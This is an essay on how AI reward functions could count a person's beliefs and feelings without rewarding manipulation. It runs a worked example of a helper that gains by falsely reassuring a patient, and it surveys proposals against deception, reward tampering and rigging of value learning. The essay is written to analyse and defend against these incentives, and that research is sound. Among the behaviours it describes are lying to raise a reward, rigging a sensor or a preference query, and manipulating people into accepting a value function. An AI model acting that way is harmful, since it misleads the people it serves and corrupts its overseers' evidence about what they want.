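Another reply is that he gives up nothing by choosing the truth. Someone who is 99% sure that only experiences matter should still pick the honest life, in case she is wrong. Critics call this the freebie problem. In Ana's formula, the honest life is worth 1 and the deceived life is worth w, so anyone with a w below 1 prefers the honest one, whether her w is 0.99 or 0. The example isolates the value of truth better than the experience machine does, but it can't measure that value, because nobody has to give anything up.

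Rowland (2017) asked people which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90% picked the one in touch with reality. But the options did not include "equally good", which is the answer a hedonist would give.

### What people say they would choose

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, deny that most people would refuse the machine once the description is free of distractions. They also deny that refusals show a concern for reality. Their main evidence comes from surveys that change the starting point.

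De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked three groups of 24 students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, then asked whether they would unplug. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the third that they were in a maximum-security prison.

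In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the effect of the starting point. In his final scenario, participants chose for a stranger who had already spent half her time in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel much better without altering what a person perceives. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports two later online surveys that asked American adults what would be best for themselves. The first had 140 participants, and the second had 101, who also heard that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

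| Study | Choice | Share preferring reality, or refusing the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Enter Nozick's original machine | 84% |
| Weijers (2014) | Choose for a stranger who has spent half her time in a machine | 45% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an undescribed life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for life as an artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for prison | 13% |
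| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a briefly described machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 47% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter a machine | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter a machine when family and friends have done so | 32% |

De Brigard concludes that people favour whatever life they already have. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for all three of his groups, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13% from the group told that reality was a prison, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. The samples are also small. The 54% represents 13 students, and the share in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

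The Monaco group is the most informative. Suppose a student's present life feels like 0.6 but is simulated, so its reward is 0.6w. If the artist's life is real and worth 0.9, its reward is higher at any w. A hedonist and someone who cares only about reality should both leave, yet half the students stayed. The experiences were supposedly better outside, so the students' choice isn't evidence that people care only about experiences. It shows that something other than w has a large effect on these answers, which also makes refusals of the original machine weaker evidence that people value reality.

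The preference for staying put may not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested that students who chose to stay wanted to keep their existing relationships, and the two surveys from 2018 followed up this idea. The share who would stay in reality fell from 58% to 32% when the scenario said that family and friends had left for machines of their own. People may value being with those particular people, or they may expect to be lonely without them, which a hedonist would also count as a reason to plug in. A hedonist would find it harder to explain the 58%, who thought refusing was best for themselves even though the machine offered vastly more enjoyable experiences and enhanced versions of their favourite people.

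In the first survey, people who had felt more depressed in the past week were also more likely to accept a place in the machine. Weijers warns that this could be chance, because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. A real link would make sense, though, because a person whose life feels bad gives up less by entering the machine.

In his 2014 study, removing irrelevant details from Nozick's scenario reduced the share of people who preferred reality by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger reduced it by another 12, and saying that she spends half her time in the machine reduced it by 12 more. He concludes that this last scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. But it may have its own bias, since the stranger's best experiences all seem to happen in the machine.

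De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes people's reluctance to such biases and to a dislike of risk. He also points out that users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences. But these users know that it is a simulation and meet other real people in it, so they have not accepted anything like Nozick's offer.

### How far the answers bear on welfare

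Many participants don't answer the question researchers ask. In Weijers's 2014 study, 34% of those who refused to plug in had rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others cited their responsibilities, although Nozick tells readers to ignore these. Philosophers did no better in Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018). They answered different versions inconsistently, and 46% of those who preferred reality misread or embellished the scenario, compared with 39% of non-philosophers.

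Some hedonists argue that even a sincere preference for reality is no evidence against hedonism. Matthew Silverstein suggests that people's desires grow out of what has given them pleasure, so a desire for reality might exist only because contact with reality usually brings pleasure. But people who refuse to plug into the machine are choosing less pleasure, so he has to suppose that an unconscious desire for pleasure makes them refuse. A more modest version of his claim is easier to accept. People might refuse because they find the thought of plugging in unpleasant and want to avoid that feeling, much as they put off going to the dentist.

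Defenders of Nozick can reply that a bias towards one's present life affects everyone who answers, including those who would stay in a machine, and that 45% of participants chose reality for the stranger even after Weijers tried to remove the bias. But a minority has always been willing to plug in, and if the question is what is good for each person, the majority's preference may not determine what is good for that minority.

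The surveys seem to me poor evidence about welfare and somewhat better evidence about what people want.

They also involve leaving one's whole life behind for good, while a helper usually makes much smaller decisions, such as whether to soften one report. A designer can't infer from a refusal to enter the tank whether Ruth would mind a softened report. The pill is closer to some of a helper's choices because it changes feelings but not beliefs. About half of the participants would take it, which suggests that people object less to an artificial mood than to an artificial world, although a pill is also more familiar than a tank.

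### What different theories of welfare would count

According to **mental-state theories**, only a person's states of mind make her life better or worse in themselves. Silverstein, de Lazari-Radek and Singer all defend hedonism, the best-known of these theories. In another version, a life goes better when the person believes she is getting what she wants, which amounts to a w of 1. A designer who accepted this version would count Ana's false comfort in full. The designer could still object to most lies, since Ana might find out, skip a treatment she needs or stop trusting her doctor. But if a helper could be sure of avoiding all such consequences, it would have no reason under this theory to be honest.

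**Desire theories** hold that a life goes better when the person gets what she wants, whether or not she knows it. Ruth's life goes better if her father is content, even if the reports never reach her. False reassurance doesn't satisfy Ana's desire to be well, but it does satisfy any desire she has to be free of dread, because that desire is about her own mind. If she also wants to know where she stands, false reassurance frustrates that desire. On this kind of theory, w depends on what each person wants. Someone whose desires were all about her own mind would have a w of 1, and the theory would agree with a mental-state theory about her. It also implies that plugging into the machine would be good for the minority who want to, which many people find hard to accept.

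On **mixed views**, feelings count, but those based on false beliefs count less. Nozick comes close to this when he says that people want their important emotions to fit the facts. But he thinks contact with reality matters whether or not a person wants it, so he isn't a desire theorist.

Suppose a mixed view sets w to 0.5 and counts any confidence above Ana's true chance of being well at a quarter of its usual weight. Reassurance alone then gives 0.55, down from 0.70, while treatment still gives 0.60, so a helper that can do only one of them now treats her. But treating her and then misleading her gives 0.625, so the helper still gains by lying. The same is true of any discount short of the full amount, unless the designer adds a separate penalty for deception.

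A mixed view also has trouble with false fears. A woman terrified of an illness she doesn't have is suffering because of a mistake, but that doesn't make her terror easier to bear. Discounting her terror because it rests on a false belief would give a helper less reason to correct her. A designer could discount only pleasant feelings, but would then have to explain why a false belief makes joy count for less but not fear.

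A designer might also decline to choose between these theories. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They object to treating preferences as the final target, partly because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and partly because utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Under this approach, whether a medical assistant may comfort Ana with a falsehood would depend on what patients, doctors and others had agreed to allow. Patients who disagreed about the value of comfort could still agree on a rule, though they would probably argue about the same cases while negotiating it.

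### Whether a learner should include a belief term

The case for a belief term starts with dread, which is real suffering. People have accepted stronger electric shocks to shorten the wait for them, and all three kinds of theory can count that distress as bad for them. Suppose a clinic can tell Ana about an untreatable condition on Monday or three weeks later, and she has no decisions to make in between. A helper rewarded only for her physical health gets the same reward on either date, so it has no reason to spare her the wait.

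A learner without a belief term also has little reason to offer honest comfort. If Ana thinks her chance of being well is 0.2 when it is 0.5, and this belief doesn't affect what she does, correcting her is worth 0 when w is 0 and 0.15 when w is 0.5. A learner without a belief term may also misread her, for example by taking her refusal of a test as a sign that she doesn't care about her health.

One argument against counting valued beliefs is that any w above zero can create an incentive to deceive. Another is that leaving the term out often matters less than one might expect, because w drops out when Ana's beliefs are accurate and her reward is linear in them. Leaving it out matters mainly when the agent decides what to tell her and when, or when her reward is nonlinear in her beliefs.

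Nozick's account of the deceived person suggests a further objection. A mother who is happy because she thinks her children are safe would not give up their safety to keep that happiness. If a learner treats her happiness as a separate good, it may offer her trades that don't reflect what she cares about. This argument is weaker for dread than for pleasure, because the same mother, lying awake over a danger she can do nothing about, might reasonably want some relief even while the danger remains.

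On balance, these arguments support counting how people feel much more than they support rewarding a helper for whatever belief produces the feeling. Company, distraction or medicine can relieve a person's dread without requiring her to believe anything false. But rewarding the feeling alone would not prevent a helper from deceiving her, because changing her belief may still be the easiest way to change how she feels.

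### Armstrong's synthesised preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. In 2019, Armstrong proposed building a person's utility function from her own mental models. The process starts with *partial preferences*, each of which compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The AI finds them by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb her as little as possible. It then generalises these preferences, weights them by intensity and adds them up.

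The resulting function covers states of the world and states of the person. Armstrong's examples of the second kind include being satisfied with life, which is purely internal, and being an honourable friend, which is mostly about behaviour. His scheme can therefore include a reward on beliefs or feelings, with a weight that comes from the person rather than the designer.

Ana's opinions about her own preferences can change these weights. Someone may be afraid of flying and wish she weren't, but want to feel a little afraid on a fairground ride. The AI would give less weight to the first fear and more to the second. If Ana disliked the idea of living on false comfort, the AI would also give less weight to false comfort.

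Armstrong also considers combining preferences about what sort of person to be so that the least satisfied preference gets the most weight. Suppose Ana scores 0.9 for being calm and 0.1 for being someone who faces facts. Her average is 0.5, but her minimum is 0.1. If the minimum is used, becoming calmer could not make up for her failure to face facts.

The scheme would correct some mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI would record happiness and respect as what he wants, and steer him away if the relationship would bring neither. To keep the AI from gaining by changing people's preferences, Armstrong takes those preferences from a single moment. But the AI could still gain by changing their beliefs. If someone's preference for being satisfied with life were recorded on Monday, the AI could satisfy it on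 Tuesday with a lie, unless he also had a strong enough preference for the truth.

He suggests that an AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting the finished function, if its designers were confident that it was safe, because people tend to reject values that a machine tells them are theirs. A reader of the proposal objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less.

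### Wanting things to be so

John Wentworth warns in *The Pointers Problem* against mistaking people's estimates for what they value. He also asks what an AI should improve, if not those estimates.

In Wentworth's account, a person's utility depends on *latent variables*, which she infers rather than observes directly. She sees colours and shapes, and infers trees, friends and other people's happiness. She acts to maximise E[u(X)], where X is the latent variables and E is the average over her beliefs. A helper can raise this average by improving X or by changing the evidence she uses to estimate it. Wentworth wants the helper to raise u(X) itself. But X is defined in her world model, and parts of that model may match nothing outside it. His example is someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts her world model will share its errors, but a more accurate model may contain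 nothing that corresponds to what she values.

Her behaviour can't supply the missing information, because she acts on her estimates. She may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily somewhere, but if none of her choices affect him, we can't infer from them how much she cares.

Wentworth's view allows a learner to take a person's dread into account. Ana's picture of the world includes herself, so she can want it to be true that she isn't frightened. Calming her with a lie would satisfy that wish, but not her wish to be well. His view rules out treating her confidence that she is well as a substitute for being well.

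In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski argues that designers shouldn't impose one way of translating between a person's picture of the world and an AI's. If an AI believed the moon was made of blue cheese, a person could have good reason to distrust its plans even if it knew her values perfectly. He thinks the AI should learn both what people value and how they would want their beliefs handled.

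Demski later used depression to illustrate the problem. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as one hidden condition. Suppose people wanted to eliminate depression and could only think of it as one thing, while an AI modeled all the separate problems but had no single concept uniting them. The AI might treat depression better than anyone, but it might also just convince people that depression had been cured while patients remained as ill as before.

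Demski suggests that the AI should use models that people themselves judge to track what they care about. A patient can believe that an outstanding psychiatrist judges her depression more accurately than she does, and so prefer the psychiatrist's estimate to her own. She could likewise want the AI's estimate to match the true state of her illness as closely as possible. If the AI's designers required only that its estimate agree with hers, it could meet that requirement by persuading her to accept its estimate.

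## Ways to count beliefs without rewarding their manipulation

A helper that maximises Ana's reward will mislead her at any belief weight above zero, because her formula counts whatever she ends up believing. A designer could prevent this by setting the weight to zero, but the helper would then ignore her dread. Several proposals try to avoid both problems. Some change which belief the helper is rewarded for, some limit how it learns what she values, and one leaves the decision to Ana.

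### Scoring the belief she should have

An *honest belief* is the belief a person would hold if given accurate evidence that was not selected to move her. The simplest remedy replaces Ana's actual belief b with her honest belief h:

R = (1 − w) · p + w · h − c.

With good evidence, h equals p, so h is 0.5 without treatment and 0.7 with it, whatever the helper tells her. Treatment scores 0.6, reassurance 0.5, and both together 0.6. These scores are the same at every w, and the helper gains nothing by misleading her.

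The helper gets the same reward for treatment whether or not it also lies, so a small convenience, such as a shorter conversation, could lead it to lie. A designer would still need a separate penalty for deception.

The larger problem is that the score leaves out Ana's actual distress. Suppose she lies awake thinking her chance is 0.2 when it is really 0.5. Her honest belief is already 0.5, so correcting her adds nothing to the score. The helper also gets no credit for breaking bad news kindly, such as by waiting until her sister can be there, because the honest belief is the same however she hears the news. With a linear reward, the formula reduces to p − c, the same result as removing w.

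A cap would restore some of this. If the formula counts the lower of b and h, the four scores stay the same, but correcting Ana's false fear now earns 0.3w. The helper gets credit for relieving unfounded fear but not for creating unfounded hope. It still gets no credit for company or distraction, which can ease dread without changing a belief.

In practice, the helper will also have to work out h. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a human and an AI with the same tastes may still choose differently if they hold different beliefs. Suppose the helper wrongly puts Ana's chance at 0.8. It would mistake her accurate 0.5 for a false fear and, under the capped formula, earn 0.3w by talking her out of it. The helper would be sincere, but it would leave Ana as misinformed as if it had lied.

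### Counting only accurate beliefs

A stricter rule counts a person's belief only when it is accurate, which could mean that it turned out to be true or that the person judged the evidence correctly.

Suppose the helper gets credit for Ana's confidence only if she is well next year. The belief part of her reward is then worth p · b on average. With treatment, that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the helper is honest and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if it misleads her, so lying still earns an extra 0.14w. The rule also gives no value to Ana's year of reasonable hope if she has treatment, correctly believes that her chance is 0.7 and then falls ill.

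If accuracy means matching the evidence she had, that year counts in full, and lying greatly reduces the reward. When w is 0.6, honest treatment gives 0.6, while treatment with a lie gives only 0.18 because her belief of 0.9 no longer counts. But nobody's belief matches the evidence exactly, so the designer has to allow some error. With an allowance of 0.1, the helper would always push her from 0.7 to 0.8.

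The rule also depends on where the designer sets zero, even though adding a constant to a reward usually changes nothing. In Ana's formula, certainty of illness scores 0 and every other belief scores more, so an excluded belief, which scores 0, counts the same as the worst belief. A designer thinking about dread might instead score her peace of mind from −1, for certainty of illness, up to 0, for certainty of health. An honest belief of 0.5 would then score −0.5, while an excluded belief would still score 0. The helper would gain by giving her any false belief, even that she was sure to be ill.

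### Cutting the path through her beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to manipulate without deciding which beliefs are good. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to define a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and suggest political beliefs as an example. Their agent scores an action a by

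U(a, Z under ā),

where Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action, such as doing nothing. The agent works out what a would do to everything else but fills in Z as it would have been under ā. It may still change Z by accident, but doing so can't raise its score.

A designer can estimate Z by simulating a policy people trust, applying a rule for how Z usually changes, or freezing Z at its present value. The table shows the effects of freezing Ana's belief at 0.5 and of the earlier remedies when w is 0.6.

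| What the helper does | Original reward | Honest belief | Accurate beliefs only | Belief frozen at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Treatment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Reassurance | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

If Ana's belief is frozen, the helper gains nothing by reassuring her. But it also gets no credit for the confidence that treatment would rightly give her. As a result, whenever w is above 0.5, treatment scores less than doing nothing, and the helper leaves her untreated.

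The designer could cut fewer of the causal paths from the helper's actions to Ana's belief. Her belief can change because treatment improves her prospects or because of what the helper says. If the objective keeps the first path and replaces the helper's statements with what a trustworthy doctor would have said, treatment scores 0.6 again, and the result is the same as scoring her honest belief.

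But the helper can use words to explain as well as to lie. If Ana refuses treatment because she overestimates its side effects, a helper whose reward excludes the effects of its words on her beliefs has no reason to correct her. To give it a reason, the designer has to specify which kinds of influence are legitimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common distinction between manipulation, which works without someone's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

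Another objection, from Abram Demski, is that cutting paths makes the agent plan with a false picture of the world. Suppose paths are cut to stop an AI from manipulating Sally, but Ben is in the same room and just as easily swayed. The AI then expects its words to change Ben's mind but not Sally's, although both hear the same thing, so its plans may make no sense.

In one of two small simulations by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short one gives 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. A helper of this kind would likewise adapt its plans to a mistaken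 belief that someone else had given Ana, and it would have no incentive to correct that belief.

The other simulation modeled a system that recommended articles to users, who grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their preferences but didn't stop it, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to manipulate people therefore protects them only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Political opinions may be stable in this sense because people hear arguments from many directions, but the beliefs of a frightened patient may not be, because she studies her doctor's every remark.

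### Protecting the evidence about what she values

Other remedies protect the process by which a machine learns what someone wants. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that treats each reward it receives as evidence about an unknown utility function u. It may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. B is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. C is the probability, given its present beliefs about u, that r is the true utility of s. If the agent has rigged its sensor to read 1, it is sure of observing 1 but not that the state is really worth 1. B and C then differ, and the constraint rules the action out.

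In an example about chess, the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose, rigs its sensor to report 1, and concludes that losing was good all along. With the constraint, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers a neutral position worth 0.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, under the constraint, the agent's belief about u after seeing the evidence will on average equal its belief beforehand. The same property limits how news can change Ana's beliefs. The agent can learn from what it observes, but it can't expect to shift its beliefs in a direction it chooses.

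Whether the constraint protects Ana depends on where the evidence comes from. Suppose the helper thinks she is equally likely to value only her health (w = 0) or only her confidence (w = 1), and that she rates the helper by her confidence minus any cost. If the helper falsely reassures her, she will certainly rate it 0.9, but the true utility is 0.9 if she values confidence and 0.5 if she values health. The distributions of ratings (B) and true utility (C) differ, so the constraint forbids the lie. Honest treatment has a utility of 0.6 under either hypothesis and gets a rating of 0.6, so the constraint allows it.

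Now suppose the evidence comes from an observer who knows Ana's true reward and can't be fooled by the helper. Lying to Ana doesn't distort this evidence, so the constraint allows it. Averaged over the two hypotheses, reassurance is worth 0.7 and honest treatment 0.6, so the helper reassures her. The constraint would also allow lying if the helper relied on Ana's ratings but had started out certain that she valued only confidence.

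The constraint therefore protects the AI's evidence. It protects a person's beliefs only when they are a source of that evidence and the AI still thinks something besides her beliefs may matter to her. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge a related gap in an appendix, where they show that some utility functions directly reward delusion.

They tested the constraint on a model with 20 states, in which the agent takes one action and receives one reward. An ordinary agent always chose a state with a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with working sensors. They left open how to extend the result to longer sequences of actions, and how to give an agent a B and a C that agree whenever nobody has tampered with the evidence.

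### Learning that the learner can't rig

A helper might also influence what it learns about Ana by choosing when to ask. Suppose she would give her peace of mind a weight of 0.6 if asked late at night, when she is frightened, and 0.1 if asked over breakfast. The helper can score at most 0.74 with the night answer and 0.62 with the breakfast answer, so it asks at night.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls such a process *riggable*. In its main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking has a reward of 10, and medicine, which is harder, has a reward of 1. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward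 functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probability.

Unriggability still permits some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess player plays white or black, and her goal is to make that colour win. Before the toss, she can swap the two goals, so that she has to make the other side win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but she swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, requires the learned reward to depend only on facts about the world that the agent is discovering.

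Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any process uninfluenceable by defining it in terms of what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing from doing so if its goal is the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on. Ana's helper could similarly use the weight she would have given at an ordinary check-up.

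One experiment compared the approaches in a simulated world of 12 squares. When both parents would say medicine if asked, the riggable agent avoided asking them and went straight for the banker's money. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but its reward under the correct goal was −0.1. The agent that used the counterfactual rule went for the doctor's stethoscope and received a reward of 0.9.

In Ana's case, this remedy protects the estimate of w but doesn't change how the helper uses it. If she would have said 0.6 at the check-up, reassurance alone still scores 0.74. The remedy also makes the helper harder to correct, if Armstrong and colleagues are right to expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. Ana may learn something about herself during her illness, and a helper tied to the answer she would have given at the check-up wouldn't take it into account.

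### Serving the person as she is now

Demski describes a proposal for a helper that judges every plan only by the person's current values. The helper has no reason to give her values that are easier to satisfy, because her later values don't count towards today's plan. Its goals will change as hers do, so it may later undo its own work, but Demski notes that it is only as inconsistent as she is. Fixing its goals to the values she held on the day she switched it on would make it more consistent, but it might then manipulate her later self or stop her from switching it off.

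Demski objects that the proposal works only while the AI can't influence the values used to judge it. An AI that could travel back in time could change them. In a less far-fetched case, designers might define the AI's goals by what a wiser version of the person would conclude. If that wiser version would reason about the AI, the AI might find a way to influence the conclusion. Demski doesn't claim that either case is likely, but he takes them as signs that the proposal avoids the basic problem without solving it.

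The helper can satisfy Ana's present values without time travel by changing her beliefs tomorrow, unless those values include a strong enough wish for the truth. The same applies to the preferences that Armstrong would record at a single moment.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a broader version of the problem, in which an AI can influence a person's whole cognitive state, including her beliefs and emotions. It compares eight objectives and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious.

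Judging everything by the person's initial state can keep her in that state. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them. Judging each moment by her state at that moment can instead reward an AI for changing her. Bob hates conspiracy theories, so the first one an AI shows him scores −100. But it also converts him, and each later one scores 100, so an AI that plans more than two steps ahead converts him.

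One could judge events by the states a person would have passed through without the AI, but then the AI couldn't improve on those states. A stricter version forbids any plan that would change how the person's state develops. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, this rules out every plan except doing nothing.

Their own proposal requires that every version of the person the AI could bring about would like the plan at least as much as inaction. It also requires that no other plan be better for one version without being worse for another. Suppose Ana's present self cares only about her health and loses 0.05 if the helper deceives her, while the self she would become after false reassurance has a w of 0.6 and doesn't mind being deceived.

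| What the helper does | Present self's score | Reassured self's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Treatment | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reassurance | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The rule forbids reassurance alone, because her present self would rather the helper did nothing. It allows honest treatment, but it also allows treatment with a lie, because both selves prefer that to inaction. The rule compares plans with inaction, so a helper can include a lie in a plan if the plan's benefit is large enough.

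### Asking what she wants to be told

A helper could also ask Ana what she wants to know and treat her answer as a limit on what it may do. She might ask to hear everything, only what she can act on, or nothing until she raises the subject. If the helper may choose only among truthful ways of carrying out her request, it can't falsely reassure her, and treatment scores highest among the remaining options at any w. Someone with a concave reward could decline a useless test without proving why she dislikes it.

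If the helper waits until the results arrive to ask Ana whether she wants to hear them, she may take the question itself as bad news. If she asks to hear nothing, the helper has to withhold good results too, because otherwise silence would mean bad news, as it did for the patients in Caplin and Leahy's model.

Ana might even give the helper permission to lie. If she remembers telling it to say her chance is 0.9 whatever the facts, hearing "0.9" gives her no information, and her belief should stay at 0.5. The lie would comfort her only if she forgot the arrangement or didn't think it through.

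A helper can also influence a patient's answer when it asks whether she wants to know something. Mentioning how upset other patients were would make her more likely to say no. If the helper gains from her choice, it has an incentive to sway her, so someone else should ask the question or set its wording in advance.

Ana may later change her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order some. Ana could likewise ask never to hear her prognosis, then demand it at three in the morning. Following her latest request respects what she wants now, but it means her earlier request can't protect her on a bad night. She could decide beforehand how to reverse the earlier request, for example by asking again the next day, though she would be deciding before she knew how the wait felt.

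### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What someone must know | Manipulation it blocks | Legitimate comfort it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score her honest belief | What fair evidence would lead her to believe | Lies told to raise the belief part of her reward | Relief from false fear, unless the formula uses a cap; kind delivery of bad news |
| Count only accurate beliefs | Her actual and honest beliefs | Lies larger than the allowed error, if accuracy means fitting the evidence and zero is in the right place | Partial relief from a false fear |
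| Cut the path through her beliefs | How actions affect beliefs, and which effects are legitimate | Deliberate influence along the paths cut | Any reassurance or explanation that uses those paths |
| Value reinforcement learning | A starting set of hypotheses about her values, and how she would rate each outcome | Tampering with evidence about her values | Little, if the hypotheses are good |
| Unriggable learning | How she would have answered without interference | Steering the estimate of w | Comfort she comes to want later, if the rule ignores new answers |
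| Serve her as she is now | Her present values | Giving her values that are easier to satisfy | Help towards an outlook she doesn't yet value |
| Ask what she wants to be told | Her answer, given before the news | Lies and unwanted disclosure | Comfort she didn't think to request |

Unriggable learning and asking Ana could work together, since unriggable learning would protect her answer, which would then limit what the helper says. Adding value reinforcement learning to unriggable learning would help less, because both mainly protect what the helper learns about her.

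The evidence for all seven approaches is thin. Proofs and toy simulations support path-specific objectives, value reinforcement learning and unriggable learning. Serving the present person is supported by arguments and small worked examples. Scoring honest beliefs, counting only accurate ones and asking Ana are untested proposals here, and the arithmetic shows only what a helper would do if it could measure everything in the formula.

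*The Hidden Puppet Master* analysed 1,035 conversations between people and AI and found that existing frameworks could identify manipulative tactics, but that the tactics did not track how far people's beliefs moved. A filter for suspicious phrases might therefore miss the remarks that changed Ana's mind most. The study recommends auditing the effect on beliefs directly, though beliefs are hard to measure even in experiments designed for it.

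Such an audit needs a baseline for the helper, just as a path-specific objective needs a default action. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* compared conversations with an AI to reading flip cards. On health questions, a model steered to manipulate led more people to reverse their beliefs than the cards did. People who talked to an unsteered model were less likely to strengthen their existing beliefs than people who read the cards. These comparisons estimate a model's average influence, but a helper would need to know what Ana in particular would have believed without the helper.

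*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested a safeguard that warns the person instead of changing the AI's objective. When an interface pointed out a manipulative AI's tactics during conversations, people's beliefs shifted significantly less. They also rated the AI about 0.85 standard deviations less ethical and 0.52 less capable. The manipulative AI deserved that loss of trust, but trust in AI in general also fell, even among people who learned of the manipulation only afterwards. A patient who had been through this might doubt an honest AI that correctly told her that her chances were good.
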